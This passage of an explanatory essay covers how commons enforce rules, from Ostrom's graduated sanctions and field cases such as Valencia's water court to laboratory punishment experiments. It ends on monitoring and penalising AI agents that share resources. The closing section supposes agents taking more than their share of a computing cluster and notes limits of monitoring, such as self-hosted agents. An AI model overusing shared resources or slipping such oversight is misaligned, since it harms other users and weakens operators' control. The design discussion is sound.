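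This argument counts against immediate exclusion but is weaker against a large first fine. A fine of 17 would deter the selfish user and still leave honest people in the group. The case against such a fine depends more on the reasons Ostrom gave. In the example, the fine is nearly two seasons' income, which a family with a failing crop may be unable to pay, and neighbours might rather overlook the violation than impose the fine.

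The example also assumes that everyone steals whenever they gain by it. A conditional cooperator would not steal merely because the first penalty is small, so a village made up mostly of such people would have much less theft than the last column implies.

### Where the ladder fails

Exclusion deters only users who value later seasons. In the example, even a user on his last warning will steal if his discount factor is below 0.625. It may be that low because he is impatient or because he expects to leave soon. A seasonal worker with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 40% chance of not returning next year has an effective discount factor of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the threat of exclusion no longer stops him.

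Members of the communities Ostrom studied had unusually strong reasons to value their place in the group. Families farmed the same plots year after year and expected their children and grandchildren to inherit them. Clear boundaries also helped, because where outsiders can strip the resource, a user who leaves something for next season may find it gone, so membership is worth less to him.

Exclusion also has to leave the offender much worse off. If the user in the example could earn 9.2 a season somewhere else, he would lose only 0.8 a season if he were shut out. The deterrent on his last warning would fall from 57 to about 4.6, and he would steal. Someone who could return under a new name might lose even less.

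The threat of exclusion also fails when the gain from breaking the rules is large enough. A user on his last warning will break them for any gain above 57, or nearly six seasons' income. If the group were certain to catch him, it could deter gains of up to 190, but he would still break the rules for a larger gain because it would exceed what he loses by being excluded.

During the drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, when the guards themselves were tempted to break the dikes, stealing water offered a large gain and seriously harmed everyone else. Suppose stolen water in such a season is worth 100 to the user in the example, because it saves his whole crop. A 30% chance of exclusion would no longer deter him, even on his last warning. To deter him, the village would have to catch more than 53% of thefts.

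Even certain detection would not deter a farmer with a clean record. He would pay a fine of 1 and no longer qualify for the low first-offence fine, a total cost of about 14. A village could treat breaking a dike as a serious crime and impose a larger penalty for the first offence. But in a drought, the punishment would come too late to save the neighbours' crops.

All of Shiwa's adult men patrolled every night, so they were almost certain to detect a violation and could stop a farmer before the water ran out. Any irreversible violation calls for this kind of prevention. The ladder in the example allows each selfish user several thefts before it changes his behaviour, which is acceptable for grass that grows back. If a single act could destroy the resource, the group would have to prevent the first one. After such an act, exclusion, the group's strongest penalty, would deprive the offender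 of nothing.

### Comparing graduated and uniform penalties

Several studies have compared graduated penalties with uniform ones, but they define "graduated" differently. In most of the models, the penalty depends on how much a person fell short or how many people are offending, and there is no record of anyone's past offences.

Shimao and Nakamaru simulated a population of 2,500 players who met in groups of four. Each player put between 0 and 1 into a common pot, which was tripled and divided equally. Each could then give up some of its score to punish the others. Strict punishment imposed the full penalty on anyone who gave less than the punisher's threshold, while graduated punishment imposed a penalty that grew with the shortfall. Players with low scores were more likely to die and be replaced by other players' offspring, which inherited their parents' behaviour with small random changes.

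After a million simulated generations, whether strict or graduated punishment produced higher contributions depended on whether players kept the same partners. When players always met the same neighbours, average contributions reached 0.99 under strict punishment and 0.71 under graduated punishment. When they met random partners, the averages were 0.49 under strict punishment and 0.82 under graduated punishment. Neighbours who meet repeatedly soon evolve to satisfy a strict punisher's threshold. Among strangers, a strict punisher keeps giving up payoff to punish in full people she may never meet again, while a graduated punisher gives up little to punish those who fell only slightly short.

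Shimao and Nakamaru suggest that strict punishment suits small, fixed societies and graduated punishment suits fluid ones. This seems to conflict with Ostrom's cases, where people in very stable villages punished mildly. But their model leaves out much of what made leniency useful in those villages, including emergencies and a record of past offences. Shimao and Nakamaru left the punishment of repeat offenders for later research. The model also gives punishers an odd advantage, since a player who harms a neighbour may fill the neighbour's vacant place with her own offspring.

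Differences between users may be another reason to graduate penalties. Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, found that fines which grow with the offence can maximise the group's total payoff. If everyone gained the same amount from breaking a rule, one fine just above that gain would be enough. When some people have much more urgent needs than others, a fine that rises with the amount taken lets those people take a little for a small penalty while still discouraging large thefts. But the model assumes that punishers lose nothing by punishing, so it can't show who would be willing to do it.

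That cost is central to the model in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020). Players belong to groups that risk a collective loss unless enough members contribute, as countries might when trying to limit climate change. Some contributors also pay a tax to support an institution that fines those who give nothing. Under the graduated policy, the fine for each free rider rises with the number of free riders in the group.

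Graduated fines alone produced more contributors but had little effect on the number who supported the institution. Results improved more when the tax that funded enforcement also fell as free riding declined. When the risk of a collective loss was low, this combination more than tripled the share of groups that succeeded, compared with a fixed fine and a fixed tax. *Optimal Control of Fractional Punishment in Optional Public Goods Game* (2024) similarly found that a penalty adjusted over time did better than a constant one in simulations. Both results favour penalties that respond to conditions in the group, which is different from being lenient with a first offender.

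The most direct test of Ostrom's version is the laboratory experiment in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024). Participants shared a commons and punished one another with penalties that were either strict or dependent on the offender's history. Some groups chose their type of penalty and others had it imposed on them. Graduated penalties were more effective in the long term, but there was only partial evidence that groups do better when they choose their own penalties. This supports the feature that most of the models leave out, though the participants did not risk losing land that their families depend on.

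## What experiments with people show about punishment

In a laboratory, researchers can let some groups fine their members, deny others the option and keep everything else the same. They can't do this with a village, because it can't go through the same season both with and without fines. Participants in these experiments play for real money, but only for an hour or two and often with strangers, so they risk less than villagers do by being careless or vindictive.

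### Talking and fining in a laboratory commons

Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner tested her ideas in experiments. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, groups whose members could fine one another, and groups that could do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes the game and its results in more detail.

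Eight people each received either 10 or 25 tokens a round and divided them between two markets. One paid a safe 5 cents per token. The other worked like a commons. If the group put in a total of *X* tokens, this market paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, split among the players in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

A group earned the most with 36 tokens in the commons, when each token earned 14 cents. One more token would add slightly less than 5 cents to the group's earnings, so the group would do at least as well if that token went into the safe market. But the player who added it to the commons would earn almost 13 cents from it. In theory, self-interested players should keep adding tokens until there are 64 in the commons, which gives them about 40% of the largest possible gain over the safe market. The table shows how much of that gain the groups actually achieved.

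| Tokens each | What the group could do | Share of possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Neither talk nor fine | 37% | 37% |
| 10 | Talk before every round | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 25 | Neither talk nor fine | −3% | −3% |
| 25 | Talk before every round | 62% | 62% |
| 25 | Fine one another | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
| 25 | Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |
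| 25 | Agree on their own limits and fines | 93% | About 90% |

With 25 tokens each and no way to talk or fine, the groups did slightly worse than if they had ignored the commons altogether.

Players mostly kept the agreements they reached by talking, although in theory talking should have made no difference, because nothing bound them to their promises. They sat and talked together before each round, then returned to their terminals and decided in private. Afterwards they learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. Players with 10 tokens broke their agreements only 5% of the time, and those with 25 tokens 13% of the time. A complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to get the culprit to keep the agreement again.

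In the groups with fines, players could see what each person had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Despite the second-order free-rider problem, players fined one another often, especially when it was cheap. They mostly fined people who had invested too much in the commons. But some players who had been fined seem to have fined low investors, whom they suspected of fining them. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge".

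The best results came from groups that designed their own system. Six groups of experienced players could decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much each person should invest. Four reached an agreement, and their members broke it only 4% of the time. The two groups that failed to agree achieved 56% of the possible gain. Whether to agree was up to each group, so the four that did may have been more cooperative from the start.

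It is less clear how much the fines added to the benefit of talking. Groups that talked once and then used fines kept 69% of the possible gain, compared with 62% for groups that talked before every round and had no fines. That difference is small given how much the groups varied. Agreements from a single discussion tend to fade, so the fines may partly have substituted for further discussion.

Marco Janssen, Ostrom and two colleagues later built a more realistic commons. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a press release about the experiment, shows the screen on which players moved avatars to collect green tokens. Tokens grew back only near others that players had left uncollected. Players again paid to punish, but this did not increase the harvest unless they could also talk. When the researchers stopped communication partway through, groups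 that had already talked continued to benefit.

Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that peer punishment did not raise cooperation or yield even when players could also make informal agreements. Talking helped much more, and Cason and Gangadharan concluded that punishment was unnecessary. By 2021, at least 24 laboratory experiments had let users of a commons talk, and all found that talking helped. Only one of seven experiments that let users fine one another found a substantial gain in efficiency.

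### Paying to punish strangers

Much of the case for punishment comes from a different game, which economists call a public goods game. In a typical version, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a joint pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the person who gave it, so the giver loses 0.6 and the group as a whole gains 0.6. Keeping a token corresponds roughly to taking an extra unit from a commons.

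The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish others when they had nothing to gain by it. In the earlier commons experiments, players stayed in the same groups, so they could benefit from a reputation for punishing cheats. Fehr and Gächter therefore compared 10 fixed groups with 18 whose members changed every round. Each group played 10 rounds with punishment and 10 without.

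*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports that players punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further the free riders fell below the group's standard. Contributions fell towards zero without punishment, but groups with fixed membership came close to full cooperation when players could punish each other. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 follow-up, none of the 240 students met the same person twice, yet about 84% paid to punish at least once. This helps explain how a commons can overcome the second-order free-rider problem, since many people will help enforce rules at some loss to themselves simply because cheating makes them angry.

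People also come to prefer groups that can punish. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran a 30-round experiment with 84 participants. Before each round, participants chose between a community where members could reward and fine one another and one where they could do neither. Only about a third chose the community with sanctions at first. By the end nearly everyone had moved there and was contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other community had collapsed. The early members of the community with sanctions had chosen to join it, though, which probably made it easier to establish a strict standard before the others arrived.

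### What punishment costs the group

High contributions don't necessarily make a group richer, because each punishment costs both the punisher and the offender something. Suppose the option to punish raises total contributions by *A* tokens and the pot multiplies each token by *m*. If the players punish *P* times, at a cost of *f* to the punisher and *F* to the offender each time, the group comes out ahead only when

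*A*(*m* − 1) > *P*(*f* + *F*).

In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group, and a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Each punishment therefore destroyed 4 tokens, and it had to bring in about 6.7 tokens of extra contributions to offset that loss. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) describe it as well known that punishment often fails to improve efficiency.

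Punishment costs the group more in this calculation than it would in a village, because in most experiments the fine disappears. In the villages, someone received it: a Japanese detective drank the sake he collected as fines, and the syndic at Castellón kept most of each fine. If the fine goes to another member or back into the common pool, the group loses only *f*. In the example, the group then breaks even once a punishment brings in 1.7 extra tokens.

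### Punishing the wrong people

Some people punish those who cooperate. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on the same public goods game played by 1,120 participants in 16 cities. Participants everywhere punished free riders, but in several cities, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had given at least as much as they had. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, and it was more common in societies with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. According to *Punishment strategies across societies*, punishment made cooperation flourish in cooperative societies but harmed it in less cooperative ones where people also punished cooperators.

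Revenge is one likely motive, and most of these experiments limited it by hiding who had punished whom. In a 2008 study, Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could punish the people who had just punished them. Contributions then declined about as fast as they did without punishment, both in fixed groups and among strangers. Players retaliated against roughly a quarter of punishments, and cooperators became less willing to punish free riders. The groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

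Many users of a real commons know who reported them and could retaliate. Valencia's weekly water court probably reduces retaliation by giving a farmer who feels wronged an alternative to getting even with his neighbour.

### When weak enforcement backfires

Outside enforcement avoids feuds between players, but it can weaken their self-restraint. In 2000, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis reported an experiment in rural Colombia in which villagers played a game about how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. After ten rounds, people in five villages could talk before each decision. In five other villages, the researchers announced a limit on each person's harvesting time, set at the level that was best for the group. They inspected each player with a probability of 1 in 16 per round and privately fined those found over the limit.

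The villagers under the rule took more than those who could talk. Part of that gap presumably reflects the benefit of talking. But according to standard theory, the rule should have helped on its own. It failed because players began to think less about the group and more about their own earnings. Economists call it crowding out when an outside penalty displaces people's existing willingness to cooperate.

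Weak enforcement seems to be a large part of the problem. In 2018 Andreas Leibbrandt and John Lynham compared quotas that carried no penalty with quotas that carried a 10% or 50% chance of one. The quotas worked better with no penalty or a 50% chance than with a 10% chance. Perhaps an occasional fine makes people see exceeding the quota as a gamble worth taking instead of seeing the quota as an obligation. But the evidence is mixed. Of six experiments on weakly enforced quotas, two found that they reduced harvests and four found that the benefit didn't last.

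It can be hard to get users to support stronger enforcement. In a 2012 experiment with Colombian fishers, 80% did not vote for enforcement strong enough to deter overfishing. Stronger enforcement against one offence can also push people towards another. Paul Bell and two colleagues reported in 1989 that players who faced a higher risk of punishment for taking too much from the commons took less from it but stole more from one another. When the risk of punishment for stealing was raised instead, players stole less but took more from the commons.

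### Learning to enforce more gently

In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) asked whether groups could learn to use penalties well after a bad start. They had 288 students manage a simulated commons for money. Some groups began with neither communication nor fines, some with both, and some with fines but no communication, a condition meant to expose them to abuse.

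Half the groups then received guidance based on restorative justice. In the commons that inspired this approach, enforcers and offenders explain themselves at a hearing, and the group tries to repair relationships and change rules that aren't working. Penalties there are graduated, starting with a warning. In the experiment, a facilitator prompted groups to discuss their approach, including whether to use fines and what the fines were for.

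Groups that started without enforcement, or with both talk and fines, quickly reached voluntary agreements that worked moderately well, but these agreements kept them from finding out how fines might improve the results. Without guidance, groups that had experienced failure tended to hold on to their first impressions and either abandoned fines or used them crudely. Groups with guidance learned to hold back and coordinate their fines, and they cooperated better.

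This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from misused punishment. But the comparison groups received no guidance, so the study can't separate the effect of restorative ideas from the effect of having someone keep the discussion on track. The participants were also all undergraduates at one American university.

### When punishment leaves a group better off

Most of these experiments varied only one or two features of the game at a time, which makes it hard to tell why their results differ. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once. They recruited 7,100 people for 360 versions of the game, with groups of 2 to 20 players and up to 30 rounds. Each version with punishment was paired with an otherwise identical version without it.

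Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In a second set of games, which the researchers used to check the first, efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop barely small enough for chance to explain.

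The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second set, punishment raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and cut it from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. These extremes probably overstate the true range, because real differences between the games accounted for only a little over a third of the variation in the effect.

Whether a group could talk was the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first set of games and used it to predict results in the second. When they scrambled the information about which groups could talk, the model's error rose by 60%, more than three times the increase for any other feature. Talking may let a group agree on what counts as an offence and who should respond, so that several people don't punish one offender while another goes unpunished. The option to reward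 others also consistently helped. The damage a fine did relative to its cost hardly mattered, although the researchers caution that this could be a quirk of the model.

Longer games made punishment more effective, but only when players could talk. A group that sets a standard early can keep the benefit for many rounds while punishing less and less. But Gächter and two colleagues found in 2008 that punishment raised earnings over 50 rounds even without communication, so talking may help groups reach the same result sooner.

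None of the 553 people who forecast the results did better than the model. The forecasters included 53 academics, who on average did no better than members of the public. Anyone designing penalties for a new setting should therefore test them in that setting before relying on experience from elsewhere.

Users also need to accept the rule. In earlier commons experiments by DeCaro and colleagues, groups complied better with limits and fines that they had voted for or worked out together. They complied poorly when the vote went against what members wanted or when they had no open discussion, even though penalties were available.

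Errors about who contributed can cancel out the benefit of punishment. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner reported in 2012 on a 50-round game in which a player who contributed had a 10% chance of appearing not to have contributed. When information was accurate, harsher penalties raised both contributions and earnings. With the errors, ordinary penalties left groups worse off than no penalties, even in the long run. Severe penalties increased cooperation enough to cover their cost, but groups still earned only about as much as they would have without punishment.

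## How local enforcement joins into larger systems, and where it has failed

Each group in these experiments had its commons to itself. Most real groups share a river, a coast or an aquifer with others, and a group that controls its own members well may still take too much from its neighbours.

Suppose the ten herders' pasture borders land that another village uses, and half the damage from each extra cow falls there. Each extra cow still brings its owner 100 and does 150 of damage, but the herders now bear only 75 of it. If all ten add a cow, each ends up 25 ahead, so they have little reason to make or enforce a rule against it. More generally, a group as a whole gains by preventing an offence only when *sc* > *g*, where *g* is the offender's gain, *c* is the total damage and *s* is the share of the damage that falls on the group. In this example, the herders would gain from preventing the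 extra cows only if they bore more than two-thirds of the damage.

Nested enforcement addresses this problem by passing such cases to a higher level.

### A court and a committee in Valencia

The farmers on each of Valencia's main canals form a separate community with its own rules. Every two or three years they elect a syndic and an executive committee, which decides when to close the canal for repairs. The syndic handles daily enforcement. He can levy fines, and when two farmers disagree about whose turn it is, he can decide on the spot who gets the water.

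A farmer who objects can go to the water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, where the syndics sit every Thursday at noon outside the cathedral. The court describes itself as the oldest institution of justice in Europe (Tribunal de las Aguas, 2026). Seven canals took part when Ostrom wrote, and eight do now. Accuser and accused speak for themselves, without lawyers or written documents, and the court decides immediately.

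In the Tribunal de las Aguas, the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision, which matters because the complaint may be about him. If the accused belongs to a canal on one bank of the river, syndics from the other bank propose the sentence, but they apply the rules and fines of the canal where the case arose. The farmers therefore get outside judges without having to accept outsiders' rules. Nobody can appeal the sentence, according to the University of Valencia's *Tribunal de les Aigües*.

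After the court session, the syndics may meet again as a committee to deal with problems that affect all the canals. The most important is deciding when farmers should start taking turns. When water is abundant, farmers take what they need whenever their canal has water, and in an extraordinary drought the crops in greatest need come first. It makes sense for the syndics to decide together, because if farmers on one canal started taking turns before the rest, the water they saved would mostly go to the other canals.

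Nearby Murcia has about 30 irrigation communities, too many for all their syndics to sit as judges, so each month officials draw names from two bowls to choose five syndics and two inspectors. The mayor presides but votes only to break a tie.

### Nine irrigation groups and one dam

In the northern Philippines, farmers run small irrigation groups called zanjeras. Robert Siy studied a federation of nine zanjeras on the Bacarra-Vintar River. They share a dam about 100 metres long, made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys it every rainy season, in some years three or four times.

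The heads of the nine zanjeras form the federation's board, which decides when to rebuild the dam. Each zanjera must send materials, workers and food for the workers, but it owes the federation no money and runs its own internal affairs. The five largest zanjeras each supply a work team, and the other four combine to form two more. The dam is divided into seven sections according to the size of the teams and the difficulty of the work, so each team can see whether the others are doing their part.

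Members worked about 16,000 days in 1980 without direct payment. The average worker owed 39 days and missed just over two. Absentees had to pay fines, and only one of the nine zanjeras had serious trouble collecting them.

When water is scarce, the whole federation manages it. The zanjeras take turns, and in very dry periods those downstream may have the entire flow for several nights. Once the others have agreed, a downstream zanjera sends some of its members upstream to close the gates there and guard them. These guards have a strong reason to stay alert, because their own fields go dry if someone reopens a gate.

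Siy found that the federation could grow more food by sending more water to the lower zanjeras, with no loss to the upper ones. But the existing division of water roughly matched what each group contributed. The three zanjeras that supplied 48% of the labour and materials received 55% of the water, and the three that supplied 22% received 20%. Changing the shares of water would have meant renegotiating the shares of work. None of the farmers Siy surveyed about their main irrigation problems complained that the distribution was unfair.

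In both systems, most offences can be settled at the bottom level, where people saw what happened, know whether the offender was in difficulty and can act before a crop dies. They also bear most of the damage (*s* is close to 1), so they have good reason to act. Ostrom adds that members of a small group can settle everyday problems face to face. A case needs to go higher mainly when someone disputes the decision, accuses an official or affects another group's supply.

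### Polycentric governance and the role of the state

Governance is polycentric when several bodies make decisions somewhat independently and none of them controls everything. The bodies may form a hierarchy, as in Valencia, or overlap, as when a city, a water district and a farmers' association each manage part of the same aquifer.

Groundwater users around Los Angeles developed a polycentric system that stopped them from overdrawing their basins. Users in the Mojave Desert, in neighbouring San Bernardino County, tried to solve a similar problem through a single agency. The area has 15 groundwater basins, some connected and some separate, but the agency treated them as one and began a lawsuit in 1966 to settle everyone's water rights. Large and small users disagreed about who had prior rights, and people in some places denied that their basin had a shortage. Users had formed no local associations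 below the agency where they could discuss these questions and deal with the different problems of each basin. The lawsuit stopped in 1974 without limiting pumping.

Local groups also need some recognition from the state. Fairén Guillén, in *The Oral and Efficient Process Before the Thousand-Year-Old the Valencian Water Tribunal*, recounts that King James I of Aragon recognised Valencia's water court after taking the city in the 1230s and gave the inhabitants the right to use the water free of tribute. The Philippine federation became a corporation in 1978 because a new law allowed only individuals and legal entities to hold water rights. Ostrom mentions that states can also supply reliable information about the resource, provide places to settle conflicts and back up local penalties.

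A state can make matters worse by taking over a commons. When Nepal's government nationalised forests to protect them, villagers felt they had lost control of them and began to overexploit them. In 1978 the government started returning forests to village control, with encouraging results.

### Did Ostrom study only the survivors?

Ostrom derived her principles from institutions that she had "specifically selected because they have endured while others have failed". Relying only on these survivors would be a serious weakness, since failed institutions might have had the same features. She therefore compared them with several failed and fragile cases.

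One of the failures was in Mawelle, a Sri Lankan fishing village where the fishers were good at making and keeping rules. They caught anchovies from the beach with nets half a mile long. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, and one spot was better for big catches, so the fishers took turns in a fixed order that gave everyone a fair chance. They rarely argued about whose turn it was. The system worked well with about 20 nets, but the fishers could not stop people from adding more.

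Each net had eight shares, so 20 nets had 160. If two sons divided their father's share, each received 1/320 of the village's catch. If one of them instead helped to launch a new net, there were 168 shares and each son had a whole one. If the new net caught no additional fish, each son's catch still nearly doubled, while every other shareholder's fell by about 5%.

A national law of 1933 limited the village to the 32 nets then in use, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then made fresh fish more valuable, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 there were 71 nets. In the 1960s two local faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more. The other fishers tried to keep the new nets out by restarting the rotation before the new nets' turn came. This led to a brawl at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets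 got their turn. The village now had 108 nets, although it could make good use of only 20 to 30.

Ostrom stresses that the fishers knew what the extra nets would do. They had suitable rules and monitored compliance, but they could not control who joined, and people with political connections could bypass them by appealing to higher authorities.

Local enforcement was even harder to establish in two Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. Both had many fishers using different equipment, so almost any limit would have favoured some over others. A national rule required trawlers to stay three miles offshore, but nobody enforced it outside the large bays.

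None of the failed cases clearly satisfied more than three of the eight principles, whereas the long-lasting ones satisfied all that applied to them. The fragile cases fell in between. The groundwater basins around Los Angeles are an especially useful comparison because they satisfied only two principles before their users reorganised and all eight afterwards. This answers part of the objection, but there are few cases, and Ostrom judged them herself, knowing how each had turned out.

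### What later reviews found

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies. Ostrom's figure of more than 100 presumably came from an earlier draft, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), which covered 112. The 2010 review drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each had succeeded and which principles it followed. It split three of the principles in two, making 11. The totals in the table vary because many studies lacked information on some of the principles.

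| Principle | Successful cases that followed it | Failed cases that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Costs match benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users have a say | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Someone monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
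| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Disputes have a forum | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| The state leaves room | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common in the successful cases than in the failed ones. Of the three that concern policing, monitoring has the strongest support, especially when the monitors answer to the users. Two forests in Nepal show the difference this can make. In one, users paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users could not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber. Graduated sanctions have moderate support. Nesting has the weakest support, because many failed cases also had it and its association with success could be due to chance.

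The 31 studies that did not mention Ostrom's principles supported them at least as strongly as the 60 that did, which suggests that the support does not come merely from researchers who know her work and expect to find her principles in successful commons. It is harder to rule out that success led to good institutions, or that trouble led to more policing. In one study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards after their forests began to decline.

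Much of the criticism that Cox and colleagues found was theoretical. Some critics thought the principles were too rigid and pointed to herders in the Sahel, who negotiate access to overlapping pastures as conditions change. Others argued that trust matters more than formal rules. In one Zimbabwean district, for example, villagers preferred to keep talking until they agreed, rather than impose penalties. Cox and colleagues accepted that the principles are incomplete and were unsure whether they apply to much larger systems.

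Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, examined 69 of the same cases to find which combinations of principles lead to success. They used a stricter test, counting a case as successful only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users were free of serious conflict and mistrust. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles and failures had 4.3, and no single principle was enough for success. Successes and failures differed most clearly in whether rules fitted local conditions and whether costs matched benefits. Adding graduated sanctions to these two raised the chance of success further.

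This review supports treating the principles as a set, so a group that copied only the monitoring and the fines could expect much less benefit. However, it is not independent confirmation, because it took its cases from the earlier review. Only 27 of those cases had information on every principle, and the contrast between successes and failures was less clear across all the cases.

### Size, newcomers and sudden change

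Field evidence is mixed on whether small groups cooperate more easily, as economists have often argued. Ostrom cites a study of 37 irrigation systems with 7 to 300 users, and Lam's study of Nepalese systems with up to 475. Neither found a clear relationship between the number of users and how well a system worked. Among forest groups, the smallest were less able to protect their forests than medium-sized ones. A likely reason is that small groups have fewer households to share the cost of a guard. If a guard costs 400 a season, each household pays 40 in a group of ten, but 4 in a group of a hundred.

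Ostrom suggested that a group's performance first rises with its size and then falls, because larger groups find it harder to reach agreement. The largest case in her 1990 book had about 15,000 users, and populations of AI agents could be far larger.

Differences between users matter most when they lead to different interests. A wealthy farmer who depends on the same canal as everyone else may take on much of the burden of organising, which helps the group. An industrial fishing company that can move elsewhere has much less reason to protect a bay than the villagers who live beside it. Newcomers can fit in if they learn and accept the rules, but when they interpret the rules differently, conflicts multiply and enforcement takes more resources. When Mawelle was short of labour, it encouraged sons-in-law to move in, and a generation later their sons wanted nets.

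Users seldom organise until they can see that a resource is becoming scarce, so they may not adapt in time if demand or technology changes quickly. The Valencians could prepare for drought because it kept coming back, but when the price of fish quadrupled in three years, the people of Mawelle had never seen such a rise. Technology can also undermine rules that used to work. Baggio and colleagues note that fishing communities often watched the waters near their own shores, but more mobile and efficient fleets now cover areas too large for them to watch. A better road can also weaken a local institution. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 48 irrigation communities in southern India in which farmers cooperated less where they had closer ties to towns and markets, perhaps because they depended less on the canal.

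The long-lasting institutions mostly escaped these pressures. Their membership was stable, and most users needed the water, grass or timber for life. Users could usually see what their neighbours took, and depletion was slow enough that a group could notice a problem and raise a penalty or change a rule before the resource was gone.

They were also roughly equal in strength. Ostrom notes that none of these communities was strongly divided by wealth, skill or ethnicity, which means few members could have ignored everyone else without suffering for it. Some zanjeras deliberately divided their land to keep members equal. Each member received one plot near the head of the canal, where water arrives first, and others further down. In a dry year the zanjera could leave the lowest section without water, and every member would lose the use of a plot.

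## What monitoring and penalties require when the users are AI agents

A zanjera member who takes water out of turn is still the same person afterwards, farming the same plots beside the same neighbours. Village enforcement depends on this and on several other conditions that nobody had to design, but somebody has to build their equivalents for AI agents.

| What enforcement needs | In a village | Among AI agents |
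|---|---|---|
| A lasting identity | A face, a family, a plot of land | A registered ID tied to an operator |
| A record others can check | Neighbours who can see an open gate | Logs of what each agent did |
| A rule precise enough to judge | A fixed turn or a closed season | A numerical limit or a reserved time slot |
| A penalty that matters | Fines, lost reputation, lost access | Lost access for the agent, lost money for the operator |
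| A way back after an error | A word with the guard, a water court | Appeals, repairs, reversal of the action |

AI agents are potentially much easier to monitor than farmers. The software that carries out an agent's actions, or the service that receives its requests, can log every request, and another program can check the log with little computation. A penalty can follow within a second, whereas a Valencian farmer with a complaint may have to wait for the water court's weekly session on Thursday.

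This could make small penalties much more effective. In the earlier example, each theft brought in 5 and the group caught three in ten, so the fine had to be about 17 to deter theft. If a log reveals every theft, a fine just over 5 is enough.

However, someone has to keep the log, and the other users must be able to see and trust it. A company can log its own agents but may not want to show competitors what they do. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that no intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs on their own machine. They suggest that agents that interact with it could report incidents instead.

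A log also records what an agent took but not whether it was entitled to take it. A program can easily check a limit of 1,000 calls an hour, but a rule against taking more than the task needs is much harder to apply, because the operator and the other users may disagree about how much that is. The Japanese villages avoided such arguments by closing the mountain. A shared computing cluster could similarly reserve some machines at certain hours and treat any other job running on them then as a violation.

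Some violations are easier to reverse than they would be in a village. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", which void or undo an agent's action, much as a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. Rollbacks could provide restitution and correct honest mistakes, but they can't restore computing time that an agent has already used. Chan and colleagues also warn that developers and users may supervise their agents less carefully if rollbacks are readily available.

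### Four things a penalty can do

Suppose an agent takes more than its share of a computing cluster, and the group halves its allowance for a week. The penalty may deter the agent from taking too much again, because doing so no longer benefits it. Even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change, it can do less harm on half the allowance. The penalty may also alert the operator, who can look for the cause. Over time, such penalties may change which agents people train and deploy, because an agent that keeps losing its allowance gets less work done.

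Deterrence is the hardest of these to achieve. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, and notes that many agents keep no memory from one interaction to the next. A possible fine can affect an agent's choice only if the agent's memory or instructions contain information about the fine. Without that information, the agent will behave the same way whether the fine is 1 or 1,000. A rate limit still restricts the agent, because the server enforces it regardless of what the agent knows.

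The group can supply the missing information. Johnson would let agents and operators look up the rules and their own standing. If the software around the model also showed the agent this information at the start of every task, the agent could take the next penalty into account even if it didn't remember being penalized before.

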